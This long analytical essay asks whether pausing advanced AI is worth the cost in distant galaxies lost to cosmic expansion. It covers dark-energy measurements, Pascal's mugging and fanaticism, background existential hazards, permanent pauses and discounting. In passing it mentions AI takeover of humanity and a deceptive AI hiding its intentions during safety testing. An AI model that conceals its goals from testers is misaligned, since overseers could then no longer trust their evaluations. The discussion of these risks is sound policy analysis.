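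Since 2024, the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps millions of galaxies, has found hints that *w* is changing. According to *Probing dynamical dark energy with late-time data* (2026), DESI's 2025 results favoured evolving dark energy over a constant at 3.1σ when combined with the cosmic microwave background, the afterglow of the Big Bang. Adding supernovae, whose brightness indicates their distance, gave between 2.8σ and 4.2σ, depending on the sample. If dark energy were constant, a 3σ deviation would arise by chance about once in 370 trials. Physicists usually require 5σ to claim a discovery.

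The evidence for evolving dark energy is mostly somewhat weaker in 2026. *DESI DR2 Results IV* (Adame, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026) reported 2.7σ with the microwave background and 3.2σ with a recalibrated version of the supernova sample behind the 4.2σ result. DESI's new measurement of the early expansion, from hydrogen absorbing the light of distant quasars, agreed well with constant dark energy and was about 2σ from the evolving model's prediction. *SPT-3G D1* (2026), which analysed South Pole Telescope data, found that two of the three main supernova samples now gave less than 3σ.

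The hint has persisted, however. *Stable cosmology under flexible covariances* (Kolonia, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether misjudged measurement errors could have produced it and found that the preference survived at about 3σ to 4σ. *Supernovae Unite* (2026) combined two large samples into one of 2,884 supernovae and found a preference of 3.3σ, although a Bayesian comparison of the same models gave only a weak preference. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reports that the final results of the separate Dark Energy Survey also “don’t quite fit the leading theory”.

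In 2025, a team at Yonsei University in Seoul went further and suggested that the expansion was not accelerating, which would have removed the main reason to expect an event horizon. Mapping Ignorance's *The universe is still accelerating* (2026) calls this a false alarm, and Lea's *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* (2026) reports astronomers' relief that the acceleration stands.

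If dark energy is evolving, its effect on the loss rate depends on how it changes from here. The best fit in *Supernovae Unite* has *w* at −0.861 today and rising. If the same formula is extended into the future, *w* passes −1/3 before space has doubled in scale. Cosmologists devised the formula to describe the past, so this extrapolation is a weak forecast, but some physical models behave similarly. In *Relaxation Dark Energy* (2026), acceleration ends between 27 and 92 billion years from now, depending on the data used, and the universe keeps expanding without an event horizon. In that case, no galaxy would move permanently out of reach, and 3/*R* would fall to zero. Delay might still lose something, because rivals could claim galaxies first and most matter may decay before settlers reach the furthest ones.

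Dark energy could also become negative and pull the universe back together in a Big Crunch. *The Lifespan of our Universe* (2025) fits one such model to the data and finds that the universe would end in about 20 billion years. Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025), in *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*, found a 93.8% preference for dark energy eventually turning negative, but only within one model. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, describes a crunch as a "remote possibility". A crunch would give humanity a fixed end date. If settlers kept spreading at near light speed for 20 billion years, the 4/*R* formula would put the loss from each year of delay at roughly one part in 5 billion, the same as Ord's rate.

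An early Big Rip would shorten humanity's reach and raise the loss rate, but the cost of a ten-year delay would change little unless that reach shrank enormously. At a survival probability of 80%, the break-even reduction for such a delay would reach a thousandth of a percentage point only if the event horizon were no more than 2.4 million light years away, about the distance to the Andromeda galaxy, the Milky Way's nearest large neighbour.

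## Whether a near-zero threshold should guide decisions

If a delay loses only the most distant galaxies, waiting ten years is worthwhile if it cuts existential risk by even two parts in a billion. With a threshold that low, the case for a pause depends almost entirely on whether it lowers or raises the risk, and very little on how long it lasts.

### The sign of the effect

Suppose a pause lowers existential risk by a tenth of a percentage point. At a survival probability of 80%, the galaxies lost to a ten-year delay offset about one part in 600,000 of that gain, and those lost to a hundred-year delay offset about one part in 60,000. Someone who cared only about the trade-off between risk and lost galaxies would have almost no reason to prefer the shorter delay.

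If the pause instead raises the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, it is a mistake however long it lasts. Even a rise of two in a billion would do more damage than losing the galaxies that move out of reach in ten years. The calculation that makes delay look almost harmless is therefore as strong a reason to reject a pause that raises the risk as to support one that lowers it.

Often nobody knows whether a pause would lower or raise existential risk. Suppose a ten-year delay would either lower or raise it by one percentage point. If the chance that it lowers risk is 51%, the expected reduction is 0.02 percentage points, or 125,000 times the break-even reduction. If the chance is 49%, the expected increase is just as large. Counting the galaxies lost to delay would change the decision only if the chance that the delay lowers risk were between 50% and 50.000008%, and no one can estimate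 it that precisely.

### Five years for a thousandth of a point

People who argue about real pauses rarely accept this reasoning in full. In *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?*, the EA Forum user Eevee (2024) asked for objections to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems. Matthew Barnett, who has since argued for accelerating AI, replied that he would not support delaying AI by five years to reduce existential risk by 0.001 percentage points, but would seriously consider supporting PauseAI if the reduction were about ten percentage points.

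Barnett rejected a reduction in existential risk of one chance in 100,000, which is 12,500 times the reduction needed to offset the galaxies lost during a five-year delay. His main reason was that delay would make billions of people wait for the better health and faster economic growth that AI would probably bring. He also thought uncertainty about the far future justified some discounting.

Another commenter, Matrice Jacobine, replied that this depends on population ethics, because on the total view an existential catastrophe is many orders of magnitude worse than a delay. Jacobine quoted Bostrom's 2003 passage in support. Barnett then asked how many effective altruists believed the passage literally and would accept a ten-million-year pause for a one-percentage-point reduction in existential risk. Habryka and Davidmanheim replied by criticizing fixed discount rates, but neither defended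 the ten-million-year pause.

Other participants disagreed with Barnett about the facts. Søren Elverlin thought a five-year delay would cut existential risk by about ten percentage points, and Greg Colbourn expected at least as large a reduction. Others questioned whether a delay would reduce risk at all. A user called Tao warned that a pause could make things worse in expectation, depending on how governments carried it out. David T suggested that a ban on language models above a certain size might push companies towards riskier ways of building AI.

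In his answer to Elverlin, Barnett distinguished two reasons for supporting a pause. Some people might support one because they think even a tiny effect on existential risk outweighs everything else. He said this resembled reasoning that is vulnerable to "Pascal-mugging". Others support a pause because they expect a moderate or large effect. He found that position ethically sound, though its empirical basis was often uncertain.

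### Pascal's mugging

In Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for a little money and promises an enormous reward in return. In the philosopher Petra Kosonen's version, from the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, the reward is a thousand quadrillion happy days in the seventh dimension. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but if the promise is big enough, paying has a higher expected value than refusing.

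Philosophers call the general pattern fanaticism. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* defines it as the claim that for any guaranteed good, however large, and any probability, however tiny, some finite prize is so valuable that that chance of it is better than the guarantee.

In 2013 Bostrom considered a future with 10^52 lives and concluded that cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. Christian Tarsney quotes the passage in *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) and remarks that even "hardened utilitarians" may find it troubling. The paper sets out an alternative to expected value for such cases. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour imagines a mugger who uses research on existential risk to make the offer.

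The break-even trade for a ten-year delay is similar. If humanity waits and survives, it loses about 30 distant galaxies, in exchange for a chance of roughly one in 600 million of saving all 20 billion. Someone could reasonably prefer to keep the 30 galaxies rather than take that chance.

The break-even reduction is a minimum, and a pause could reduce existential risk by far more. A one-dollar ticket with an even chance of winning a million dollars would still be worth buying if the odds were one in 900,000, but that does not make the actual ticket a long shot. Likewise, a pause that cuts existential risk by a full percentage point is not a Pascal's mugging just because a much smaller cut would have been enough to justify it.

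*AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (Thornley, 2026) points out that the charge of Pascal's mugging depends on the probability that a particular action averts the disaster, which can be minute even when the disaster is likely. For governments considering a joint pause, that probability is the amount by which the pause would reduce the risk. For a single protester it is far smaller, because one person is unlikely to decide whether the pause happens. The blog post *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* therefore does not fully answer the charge, because it defends AI safety work by citing the probability of the disaster itself. It reports that people in the field, when asked how likely human extinction was in the next decade, gave figures such as 10%, 20% or 50%, and never one in a sextillion.

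### How small is too small

People routinely act on small probabilities. "Most* small probabilities aren't pascalian" (Lewis, 2023) gives the example of jet engines, which fail about once in 400,000 flight hours. Airline pilots rehearse for such failures, although they cause a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Lewis proposes that a probability of one in a million or more should never raise worries about Pascal's mugging, and says that one in ten billion "seems reasonably pascalian".

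Other writers have proposed cut-offs below which people should ignore a probability. Kosonen reports that the eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose one in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, a risk reasonable people usually ignore. The mathematician Condorcet chose one in 144,768. Bradley Monton, whose *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* defends treating very small probabilities as zero, has suggested one in two quadrillion.

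| Probability | What it is |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | The cut for which Barnett might accept a five-year delay |
| 1 in 100 | The cut that Bostrom considers worth ten million years |
| 1 in 10,000 | Buffon's cut-off |
| 1 in 100,000 | The cut that Barnett considers too small for five years |
| 1 in 144,768 | Condorcet's cut-off |
| 1 in 1 million | The level at and above which Lewis sees no Pascalian problem |
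| 1 in 600 million | The break-even reduction for ten years of lost galaxies |
| 1 in 10 billion | A probability that Lewis finds reasonably Pascalian |
| 1 in 2 quadrillion | Monton's cut-off |

The trade Barnett rejects is ten times above Lewis's cut-off, so calling it a Pascal's mugging is not enough to dismiss it. Bostrom's example involves a one-in-a-hundred chance, which nobody in the table would ignore. The example is hard to accept literally because it involves a ten-million-year wait and assumes that the wait would have no downside except lost time. Of the risk reductions in the table, only the ten-year break-even figure falls in the range where the cut-offs differ substantially.

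Even a reduction that small counts if people ignore only improbable *outcomes*, because an existential risk of 20% is too probable to ignore. To dismiss the reduction, they would have to ignore improbable *situations*. Either humanity survives whether or not there is a pause, or it perishes either way, or the pause makes the difference. If the third situation is improbable enough to ignore, the pause appears to achieve nothing. Kosonen calls this the No Difference Argument and considers it the strongest of the three arguments she examines for using cut-offs against longtermism, the view that the far future matters most.

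She replies that such a rule fails when many people each make a small contribution. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* describes the philosopher Richard Chappell's version of this objection. An asteroid is about to end all life on Earth, and a billion people can each make a moderate sacrifice that has a one-in-a-billion chance of stopping it. If each person's action is to fire a missile, firing them all gives about a 63% chance of success. But if everyone ignores probabilities below one in 100 million, nobody fires. A ten-year pause that only just broke even would reduce existential risk by about as much as one or two of these missiles.

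If the rule allows people to consider what they could achieve together, the missiles count, and so do the many small measures that together might make AI safer. Kosonen concludes that the No Difference Argument fails in that case. *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (Kosonen, 2023) discusses the problem in more detail.

Pauses can produce the same puzzle on their own. Suppose a ten-year pause reduces existential risk by one percentage point, with the reduction spread evenly over the decade. Each hour of the pause then reduces the risk by about one in nine million. Someone who ignored all probabilities below one in a million would approve of the whole pause but reject each hour of it. Lewis suggests taking a probability seriously if at least one reasonable way of dividing up the risk makes it one in a million or higher.

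### The price of rejecting fanaticism

Fanaticism is hard to reject without accepting something else that seems wrong. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine someone on their deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers ten years instead, with a probability of 99.9%. The next offer is a hundred years at 99.9% of that probability, and so on. Each trade looks good, but after 50,000 of them, the person has a ticket for 10^50,000 years and less than one chance in 10^21 of receiving them.

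The person has three options. They can refuse one of the trades, turning down an enormous gain because of a tiny extra risk, which Beckstead and Thomas call timid. They can accept all the trades, which Beckstead and Thomas call reckless and which is close to what Wilkinson means by fanaticism. Or they can deny that a long series of improvements must add up to an improvement.

Wilkinson argues that avoiding fanaticism has an even stranger drawback, because what people ought to do now would depend on remote events they cannot affect. One way to avoid fanaticism is to put a ceiling on a universe's total value. An extra happy life then adds less if more happy lives have already existed, so the case for a long shot today could depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt. Jeffrey Russell, who examined related arguments in *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (2021), has objected to this one,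 and Wilkinson defends it against his objections in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

A ceiling on value would not make the lost galaxies a better reason to hurry. If 20 billion galaxies bring the total value close to the ceiling, losing 30 of them makes almost no difference, whereas early extinction still loses nearly all of that value.

Some philosophers try to avoid the choice. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), Eric Schwitzgebel suggests that people can stop using formal decision theory when it leads to paradox, as they managed without it for most of history. Tarsney favours a middle position that he calls permissivism, according to *Summary: Against Anti-Fanaticism*, an outline of one of his papers. A permissivist has incomplete preferences and so is neither fanatical nor anti-fanatical. They could decline a pause that cut existential risk by two in a billion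 without having to condemn someone who accepted it.

### Estimates coarser than the threshold

A more practical objection is that no one can measure existential risk to within two parts in a billion. In Eevee's thread, Jacobine used forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus to put the chance of an AI catastrophe by the end of the decade below 2%, while Colbourn's estimates for the coming years were around 50%. Well-informed people can therefore disagree by hundreds of millions of times the threshold.

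Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, distinguishes known chances from degrees of belief. A fair roulette wheel with 38 pockets has a known one-in-38 chance of stopping at 12, but a gambler in an unfamiliar casino also has to guess whether the wheel is fair. Estimating the effect of a pause is much more like the second case. Rethink Priorities argues that evidence is often too coarse to determine very small probabilities of this sort, which can justify rounding them down to zero. Someone who could not tell whether a pause would improve safety might then count its effect on safety as zero and reject the pause because of the tiny but fairly certain loss of galaxies.

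However, a rough estimate can show that a pause passes the threshold, even if people cannot detect a cut in risk as small as two in a billion. If the evidence suggests that a pause would lower the risk by one to three percentage points, even the low end of that range is six million times the ten-year threshold.

This answer works only if the evidence shows whether a pause would raise or lower the risk. Suppose a pause will change the risk by one percentage point, and the chance that it lowers the risk is somewhere between 45% and 55%. The expected effect is then somewhere between a rise of a tenth of a point and a fall of the same size. Either is about 600,000 times the size of the threshold, so a more exact loss rate would not help anyone choose between them. The objection is right that the threshold gives no guidance here, but that doesn't favor going ahead with AI over pausing.

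### Certain harms and speculative gains

Barnett's deeper objection is that a pause would impose large, predictable harms for gains that are hard to predict. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (Barnett, January 2026) estimates that a ten-year delay would mean the deaths of nearly a billion people whom faster medical progress might have saved. Barnett would accept a one-year delay for a ten-point reduction in extinction risk, but not a ten-year delay for one point. He notes that almost nobody would support a devastating war because someone had calculated that it would bring benefits over the next billion years. Experts cannot even agree on the effects of housing policy over the next 20 or 30 years.

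On the total view, a billion deaths raise the break-even reduction only slightly. In 2013, Bostrom described a conservative scenario in which humanity never leaves the Earth and a billion people live here at any time for another billion years. That future contains about 10^16 lives, as Thorstad (2023) recounts in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. A billion deaths are a ten-millionth of that total, so reducing existential risk by 0.00001 percentage points would make up for them. This is 100,000 times smaller than the one-point reduction that Barnett considers too small to justify a ten-year delay.

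To reject the trade, Barnett therefore has to reject one of its premises. He argues that AI systems that destroyed humanity would probably build a civilisation of their own and might spread across the cosmos, so the future would not be empty even though the eight billion people alive today would die. A forum user called Denkenberger replied that human-run and AI-run futures are very unlikely to be equally valuable, so the stakes remain astronomical. Barnett answered that preventing a takeover now might only postpone it. Denkenberger agreed that this was likely, but argued that the stakes would be astronomical even if humanity were 99.9999999% certain to lose control eventually.

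A rough calculation shows how much this last step relies on tiny probabilities. If an AI-run future would be half as good as a human-run one, and preventing a takeover now has a 1% chance of leading to permanent human control, a pause that cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point would raise the future's expected value by 0.005%. That gain is 25,000 times the value of the galaxies lost in ten years. If the chance of permanent control is instead one in a billion, as in Denkenberger's extreme case, the value of the lost galaxies is 400 times the gain. The pause then lowers expected value on the total view, even though the stakes are still enormous in absolute terms.

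The harms of delay are also less certain than Barnett suggests. Charlie Guthmann, another commenter, objected that people cannot claim to be clueless about AI's long-term harms and then treat its benefits as guaranteed. He pointed out that new drugs take about seven years or more to win approval, and that even very capable AI would need laboratories and trials.

An argument for a pause need not depend on a forecast over billions of years, because it can rest on the risk that AI kills everyone in the next few decades. The further claim that survival now makes a good future likely for billions of years is much harder to support. Tarsney (2023) models this kind of reasoning and finds that the case for prioritising the far future looks robust if people simply maximise expected value and don't mind relying on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs, but is less clear if they do mind.

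### Supporting a pause without the near-zero threshold

Advocates of a pause could drop the claim that any reduction in existential risk is enough and ignore reductions smaller than one in a million, or 0.0001 percentage points. For delays shorter than about 6,000 years, this minimum would be stricter than the one set by the lost galaxies. It would make no difference to Elverlin, who expects a five-year delay to reduce the risk by 100,000 times that amount. Monton's much lower cut-off would be stricter than the minimum set by the lost galaxies only for delays of less than two minutes.

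The argument that losing a few distant galaxies is a poor reason to hurry still holds, because it depends on a delay losing only a small share of the future, not on a tiny chance of an enormous gain. The case against a pause that would probably raise existential risk also holds.

Advocates can no longer argue that any realistic delay is worthwhile just because it might help slightly. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, calls it naive to say that preventing extinction should come before everything else even if the chance of success is one in a quadrillion. He adds that it is difficult to find a view of small probabilities that undermines the case for mainstream longtermist projects without also undermining the case for seatbelts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. But a five-year delay to AI could lead to many deaths, whereas wearing a seatbelt has almost no downside.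 To defend such a delay against Barnett, an advocate would have to estimate how many percentage points of existential risk it removes and compare that reduction with what people alive today would lose.

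## Other costs of waiting: danger, permanence and discounting

Losing the outermost galaxies is probably the smallest downside of delaying advanced AI. Something else could destroy humanity while it waits, the pause could become permanent, and anyone who gives less weight to later well-being will value a postponed future less. Each of these downsides can be millions of times larger than the loss of galaxies, even without counting the people who would die during the delay.

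### Adding costs to the loss rate

For a short delay, the break-even reduction is approximately the survival probability times the share of the future's value that the delay loses. With galaxies as the only loss, that share was *gD*, where *g* is one in 5 billion and *D* is the delay in years. Now let *h* be the background hazard, *δ* a yearly discount rate, and *q* the chance that a pause never ends. The share lost is then approximately

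(*g* + *h* + *δ*)*D* + *q*.

The losses from galaxies moving out of reach, danger and discounting grow with the length of the delay, but the chance that a pause becomes permanent doesn't necessarily. To get its contribution to the yearly loss rate, divide that chance by the length of the pause in years. A 2% chance of permanence adds 0.2% a year for a ten-year pause and 4% a year for a six-month pause.

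The break-even reduction now refers to the risk from AI itself. Waiting adds risk from other causes, and AI has to become safer by enough to offset that added risk.

### Other dangers during the wait

Suppose the background hazard is 0.1% a year, and advanced AI would end it if all went well. A ten-year wait then carries about a 1% chance of never reaching the AI era. If AI built today would very probably go well, it has to become about one percentage point safer over those ten years for the wait to break even. If the chance of surviving AI built today is 80%, it has to become 0.8 points safer. Either reduction in risk is about five million times the one needed to make up for the lost galaxies.

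A hazard of 0.1% a year is close to some published estimates, but only if they include technologies that don't exist yet. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) uses estimates from Ord's *The Precipice*. The chance of an existential catastrophe per century is estimated at about one in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, and about one in 10,000 each for natural pandemics and all other natural disasters combined. Together these add up to only 0.003% a year. Engineered pandemics and other future technologies, including unforeseen ones, add about 8% per century, or 0.08% a year on average.

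McAleese compares these dangers with what a year of safety research might achieve. He guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that researchers would need about 50 years to bring this close to zero. With steady progress, each year of delay would remove about one percentage point of risk, 300 times the 0.003% it would add. If those older dangers were the only ones, people could put off building superintelligence for a thousand years. McAleese calls his estimates very uncertain, but he notes that an error of a factor of ten would not reverse such a lopsided comparison.

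The danger from future technologies, at 0.08% a year, is still only a twelfth of what McAleese expects safety research to remove. But that danger may not be spread evenly over time. If the whole 8% fell within the next eight years, each of those years would add about one percentage point, roughly what safety research would remove, and delay would no longer lower total risk.

The order in which technologies arrive also matters. A safe superintelligence could help people survive engineered viruses and later dangers, but only if it arrives before them. McAleese does not think this is enough reason to hurry, because hurrying also leaves less time to make AI safe. He prefers to slow dangerous technologies in general while speeding up protective ones. A pause that also covered dangerous biology would add less background hazard, so it would not need to reduce AI risk as much to be worthwhile.

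### Binder's rule for when to stop waiting

In 2021, Binder published a small model of when to launch a superintelligence. Bostrom summarises its result in a footnote, saying that the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard.

Let *p* be the chance that a launch today would go well. Waiting another year raises this chance by some amount Δ*p*, but humanity survives the year only with probability 1 − *h*. Waiting is better if

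(1 − *h*)(*p* + Δ*p*) > *p*,

which is approximately the same as Δ*p*/*p* > *h*. People should therefore keep waiting while the chance of success grows by a larger percentage each year than the hazard, and launch when it no longer does. This is the break-even formula applied to one year at a time.

Suppose the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, while the hazard from other sources is 0.1% a year. The first year of waiting removes two percentage points of AI risk, which raises the chance of success by 2.5% in relative terms, or 25 times the hazard. The best time to launch is after about 28 years, when the risk from AI is down to 1% and another year would remove only a tenth of a point while adding as much danger from elsewhere. Humanity's overall chance of avoiding existential catastrophe is then about 96%, compared with 80% if it had launched immediately.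 If lost galaxies were the only cost of waiting, the best wait would be about 175 years.

The best wait is shorter when safety research progresses slowly. If research removed less than 0.4% of the remaining risk each year, people facing that 20% risk should launch at once, unless they expected a later breakthrough. If the hazard never fell, a humanity that never launched would eventually die out, so even a very dangerous AI would be worth trying at some point if nobody could make it safer.

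The model also suggests why governments might launch too early. In the same example, a government that saw a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction, perhaps in a war, would accept a 9% risk from AI, while humanity as a whole should wait until the risk is 1%. A safety technique that cut the risk from 15% to 8% could then backfire, because the government would launch immediately, before a more careful project could reduce the risk to 1%.

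Binder takes the hazard as given, but a pause might change it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that faster technological development usually lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, even if it makes the near future more dangerous. Humanity then spends less time at each dangerous level of technology and becomes rich sooner, which makes it willing to give up more for safety. The abstract of a later version, posted in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), concludes that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and "may easily be high".

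This argument against slowing all technology together is weaker against a pause in AI alone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make an exception for cases where acceleration adds to the danger, and advanced AI could be one of them. A commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* also doubts that stagnation would be dangerous. If growth stopped for a thousand years, the commenter expects the hazard would fall almost to zero, because nobody would be inventing new ways to destroy the world. But existing nuclear weapons and climate change would remain. On McAleese's figures, those older dangers would leave a hazard of about 0.003% a year, and a ten-year delay would have to remove only 0.02 percentage points of AI risk.

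### Pauses that never end

If nearly all the value of the future depends on advanced AI, a pause that never ended would itself be an existential catastrophe. A 2% chance of a permanent pause reduces the future's expected value by 2%. At a survival probability of 80%, the pause would have to remove about 1.6 percentage points of AI risk to make up for this, however long it was meant to last. Waiting 100 million years would put 2% of galaxies out of reach. Even a one-in-a-million chance of permanence loses as much expected value as the galaxies that would become unreachable during a 5,000-year wait.

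The 2% is only an illustration, and nobody has a reliable estimate. In 2023, Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance of open-ended legal restrictions that would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years. He considered a permanent ban possible but not particularly plausible. If one in twenty of these open-ended bans lasted forever, his range would imply a 0.5% to 2.5% chance of a permanent ban.

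Barnett expects an AI pause to be hard to end, as some earlier moratoriums were. Scientists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, but the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests led to a treaty that still bans them above ground. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended some nuclear power for three months and then decided to abandon it altogether. If companies have to prove that a new AI system is safe, they may never manage it, because a deceptive system could hide its intentions during testing. Computers would also keep improving during the pause, so lifting it might cause a sudden jump in AI abilities, which would look more frightening the longer the pause had lasted.

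He also thinks a long pause would require extreme enforcement. Any country that broke the agreement could become enormously rich, and training advanced AI would keep getting cheaper until small groups could afford it. Enforcing the pause for more than a few decades might take a world government with intrusive surveillance, which could do lasting damage to political culture even if the pause ended.

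One reply is that countries would almost certainly end a pause rather than accept a global police state. International agreements more often fail because countries break them or refuse to sign them than because they turn into tyrannies. This makes a pause less likely to last. It also puts Barnett's two worries in tension, because the harder a pause is to enforce, the less likely it is to become permanent.

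Another reply is that a long pause is possible without tyranny. Regulation has held back nuclear power in the United States for decades while the rest of the economy kept growing. Similar restrictions on AI might work through ordinary institutions, especially since only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. This makes a fifty-year pause more believable, but it is poor evidence about whether a pause could be permanent, because few modern bans on a technology are much older than that.

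A pause that lasts too long but eventually ends does far less damage than one that never ends. Suppose a one-year pause has a 10% chance of continuing for another fifty years. Its expected length is then six years, so a background hazard of 0.1% a year reduces the expected value of the future by about 0.6%. That is less than a third of the loss from a 2% chance that the pause becomes permanent.

How likely a pause is to become permanent also depends on who imposes it. Bostrom points out that if the leading AI company stops voluntarily to use its lead for safety work, the pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, particularly if it grows out of a political movement that stigmatises superintelligence itself. A tightly enforced international ban is the most likely to become permanent, because development could not continue anywhere else.

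Bostrom describes how such a ban could continue indefinitely without anyone intending it. People might postpone the launch each time the date arrived, like a swimmer at the edge of cold water who keeps waiting another minute. Even without procrastination, the people in charge might always be healthy enough to prefer a few more decades of safety research, and their successors might too. He thinks competition would probably prevent this unless a single country or international body controlled the timing.

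There was no sign of such control in 2026. In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "We can't pause" because China would not, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). While governments think this way, any long pause is unlikely, not just a permanent one.

### Danger that continues after AI

Humanity may go on facing existential dangers even if advanced AI goes well. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High Risk, Low Reward*, summarises a model of how much this would reduce the value of the future. Every century is worth the same amount *v* if humanity reaches it, every century carries the same existential risk *r*, and a catastrophe leaves nothing. The future is then worth

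*v*[(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + …] = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

At a risk of 20% a century, the sum is 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … = 4, so the expected future is worth only four centuries like this one, however large the universe is. At a risk of 0.1% a century, it is worth almost a thousand centuries.

A high risk also limits the value of making one century safer. Removing all of this century's risk gains only one more century's worth of value, because the danger returns in the next. If the risk is 20% a century, lowering this century's risk by one percentage point is worth a twentieth of a century, or five years. Growth in value does not help much. The full paper, *High risk, low reward*, considers a future in which value grows in proportion to time, so that the tenth century is worth ten times as much as the first. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth only half as much as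 the present century. If value grows with the square of time instead, the same reduction is worth four and a half centuries at the present century's value.

Thorstad disputes the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. The exchange rate depends on the share of the future's value that a year's delay loses, which is large under Thorstad's assumptions. It does not depend on the claim Thorstad disputes, because the total value of the future cancels out.

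A risk of 20% a century is about 0.22% a year. Suppose AI makes life far better but leaves this danger unchanged. A one-year delay then brings a 0.22% chance that the good era never begins. If it does begin, its expected length is still about 450 years, so each year of delay loses about 0.2% of the era's expected value. This is more than ten million times the loss rate from lost galaxies. At a survival probability of 80%, reducing AI risk by one percentage point justifies less than six years of delay, instead of 60 million.

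The calculation assumes that life after AI is far better than life now. If AI made each year ten times as good, the loss rate would be nearly nine-tenths of the calculated rate. If AI did not change the value of a year, as in the simplest version of Thorstad's model, delaying it would lose nothing.

If this danger stays constant at 0.22% a year, humanity can expect to last about 450 years, and after surviving a year of delay, it can still expect another 450. The only loss from the danger is therefore the 0.22% chance of a catastrophe during that year. Also deducting one part in 450 for the year that passed would count the same loss twice.

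A similar mistake is to use an estimate of total existential risk as the background hazard. This counts the danger from AI twice, because the survival probability *s* already accounts for it. Ord puts existential risk this century at one in six, but that includes a one-in-ten chance of a catastrophe from AI. Without AI, his figure is closer to McAleese's 8% a century.

### If the danger eventually passes

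Many people who think existential risk is high now expect it to fall later. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase of Carl Sagan's. The hypothesis can restore enormous value to safety work, but only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. Suppose the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.01% a century after that. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth 160 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts fifty centuries instead, the same reduction is worth only a tenth of a century, because humanity will almost certainly not survive until the safe period.

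The effect on the cost of delay depends on what ends the danger. If the danger passes after two centuries whether or not AI has arrived, delaying AI by a year does not expose people to any more of it. The delay loses about one good year out of an expected 640,000, a loss rate of less than 0.0002%. But if AI itself would end the danger, each year of waiting adds a year of danger, and the loss rate is still 0.22%.

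Someone who gave these two possibilities equal chances would have a loss rate of about 0.14%. The rate is this high mainly because AI might be what makes humanity safe. If AI would not make humanity safe, even serious doubt about whether the danger ever passes has little effect on the loss rate. With an even chance that the danger lasts forever or passes by itself, the rate is only about one in 320,000, because almost all the expected good years are in the future where it passes.

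Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass. People consider present risk high because technology has become so destructive, and future technology will probably be even more powerful. Some hope that humanity will become wiser or more united, but uniting the world would give the government of a country with 5% of the world's population only twenty times as many people to protect, and the governments of India and China less than seven times as many. He thinks risk would have to fall by a much larger factor.

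He also considers an earlier version of Aschenbrenner's argument that wealth will bring safety. That version treats consumption as the source of risk, whereas the dangers that worry most pessimists come from technology. Countries also tend to underfund protection that benefits everyone, and protective technology can itself be dangerous. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids from the Earth could also steer them towards it.

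However, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI will end the dangerous period, because it raises too many other questions for one paper. This possibility matters most for the timing of AI. His assumption of constant risk is also open to objection, because once people live around many stars, a single disaster is much less likely to reach them all. A hostile AI might be an exception, since it could follow the settlers. Even a constant risk of 0.01% a century would leave almost no chance of surviving for ten billion years, which seems too pessimistic for a civilisation spread across galaxies.

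### Discounting later well-being

At a discount rate of 1% a year, each year of delay loses about 1% of the future's value, which is 50 million times the loss from galaxies moving out of reach. If the probability of survival is 80%, reducing AI risk by one percentage point justifies only about fifteen months of delay, and a ten-year delay must reduce the risk by 8.4 percentage points to break even.

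At a 3% discount rate, which Bostrom uses as a medium rate, a ten-year delay would have to remove 28 percentage points of risk, which is impossible if the risk starts at 20%. Even removing that risk completely would justify a delay of no more than about seven years.

Discounting can favour delay, because it gives more weight to the near future that an AI catastrophe would destroy. In Bostrom's models of people alive today, discounting favours a later launch if AI makes life longer but no better, but it can favour an earlier one if AI makes life much better. The figure of 1% per year of delay assumes that life after AI is far better.

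There are two different reasons to discount. The first is that most people seem to have some pure time preference, meaning they care less about well-being just because it comes later, and one could argue that a democratic government should respect that preference. The second is that discounting prevents an enormous future from outweighing every present concern.

The main objection to pure time preference is that an event's date seems irrelevant to how much it matters. At a discount rate of 1% a year, one life today counts for as much as about 20,000 lives a thousand years from now. This seems hard to justify, since those people's pain and happiness would be as real as ours. Thorstad's work suggests that anyone who wants to limit the influence of the far future may not need pure time preference, because the expected future is already small if risk stays high.

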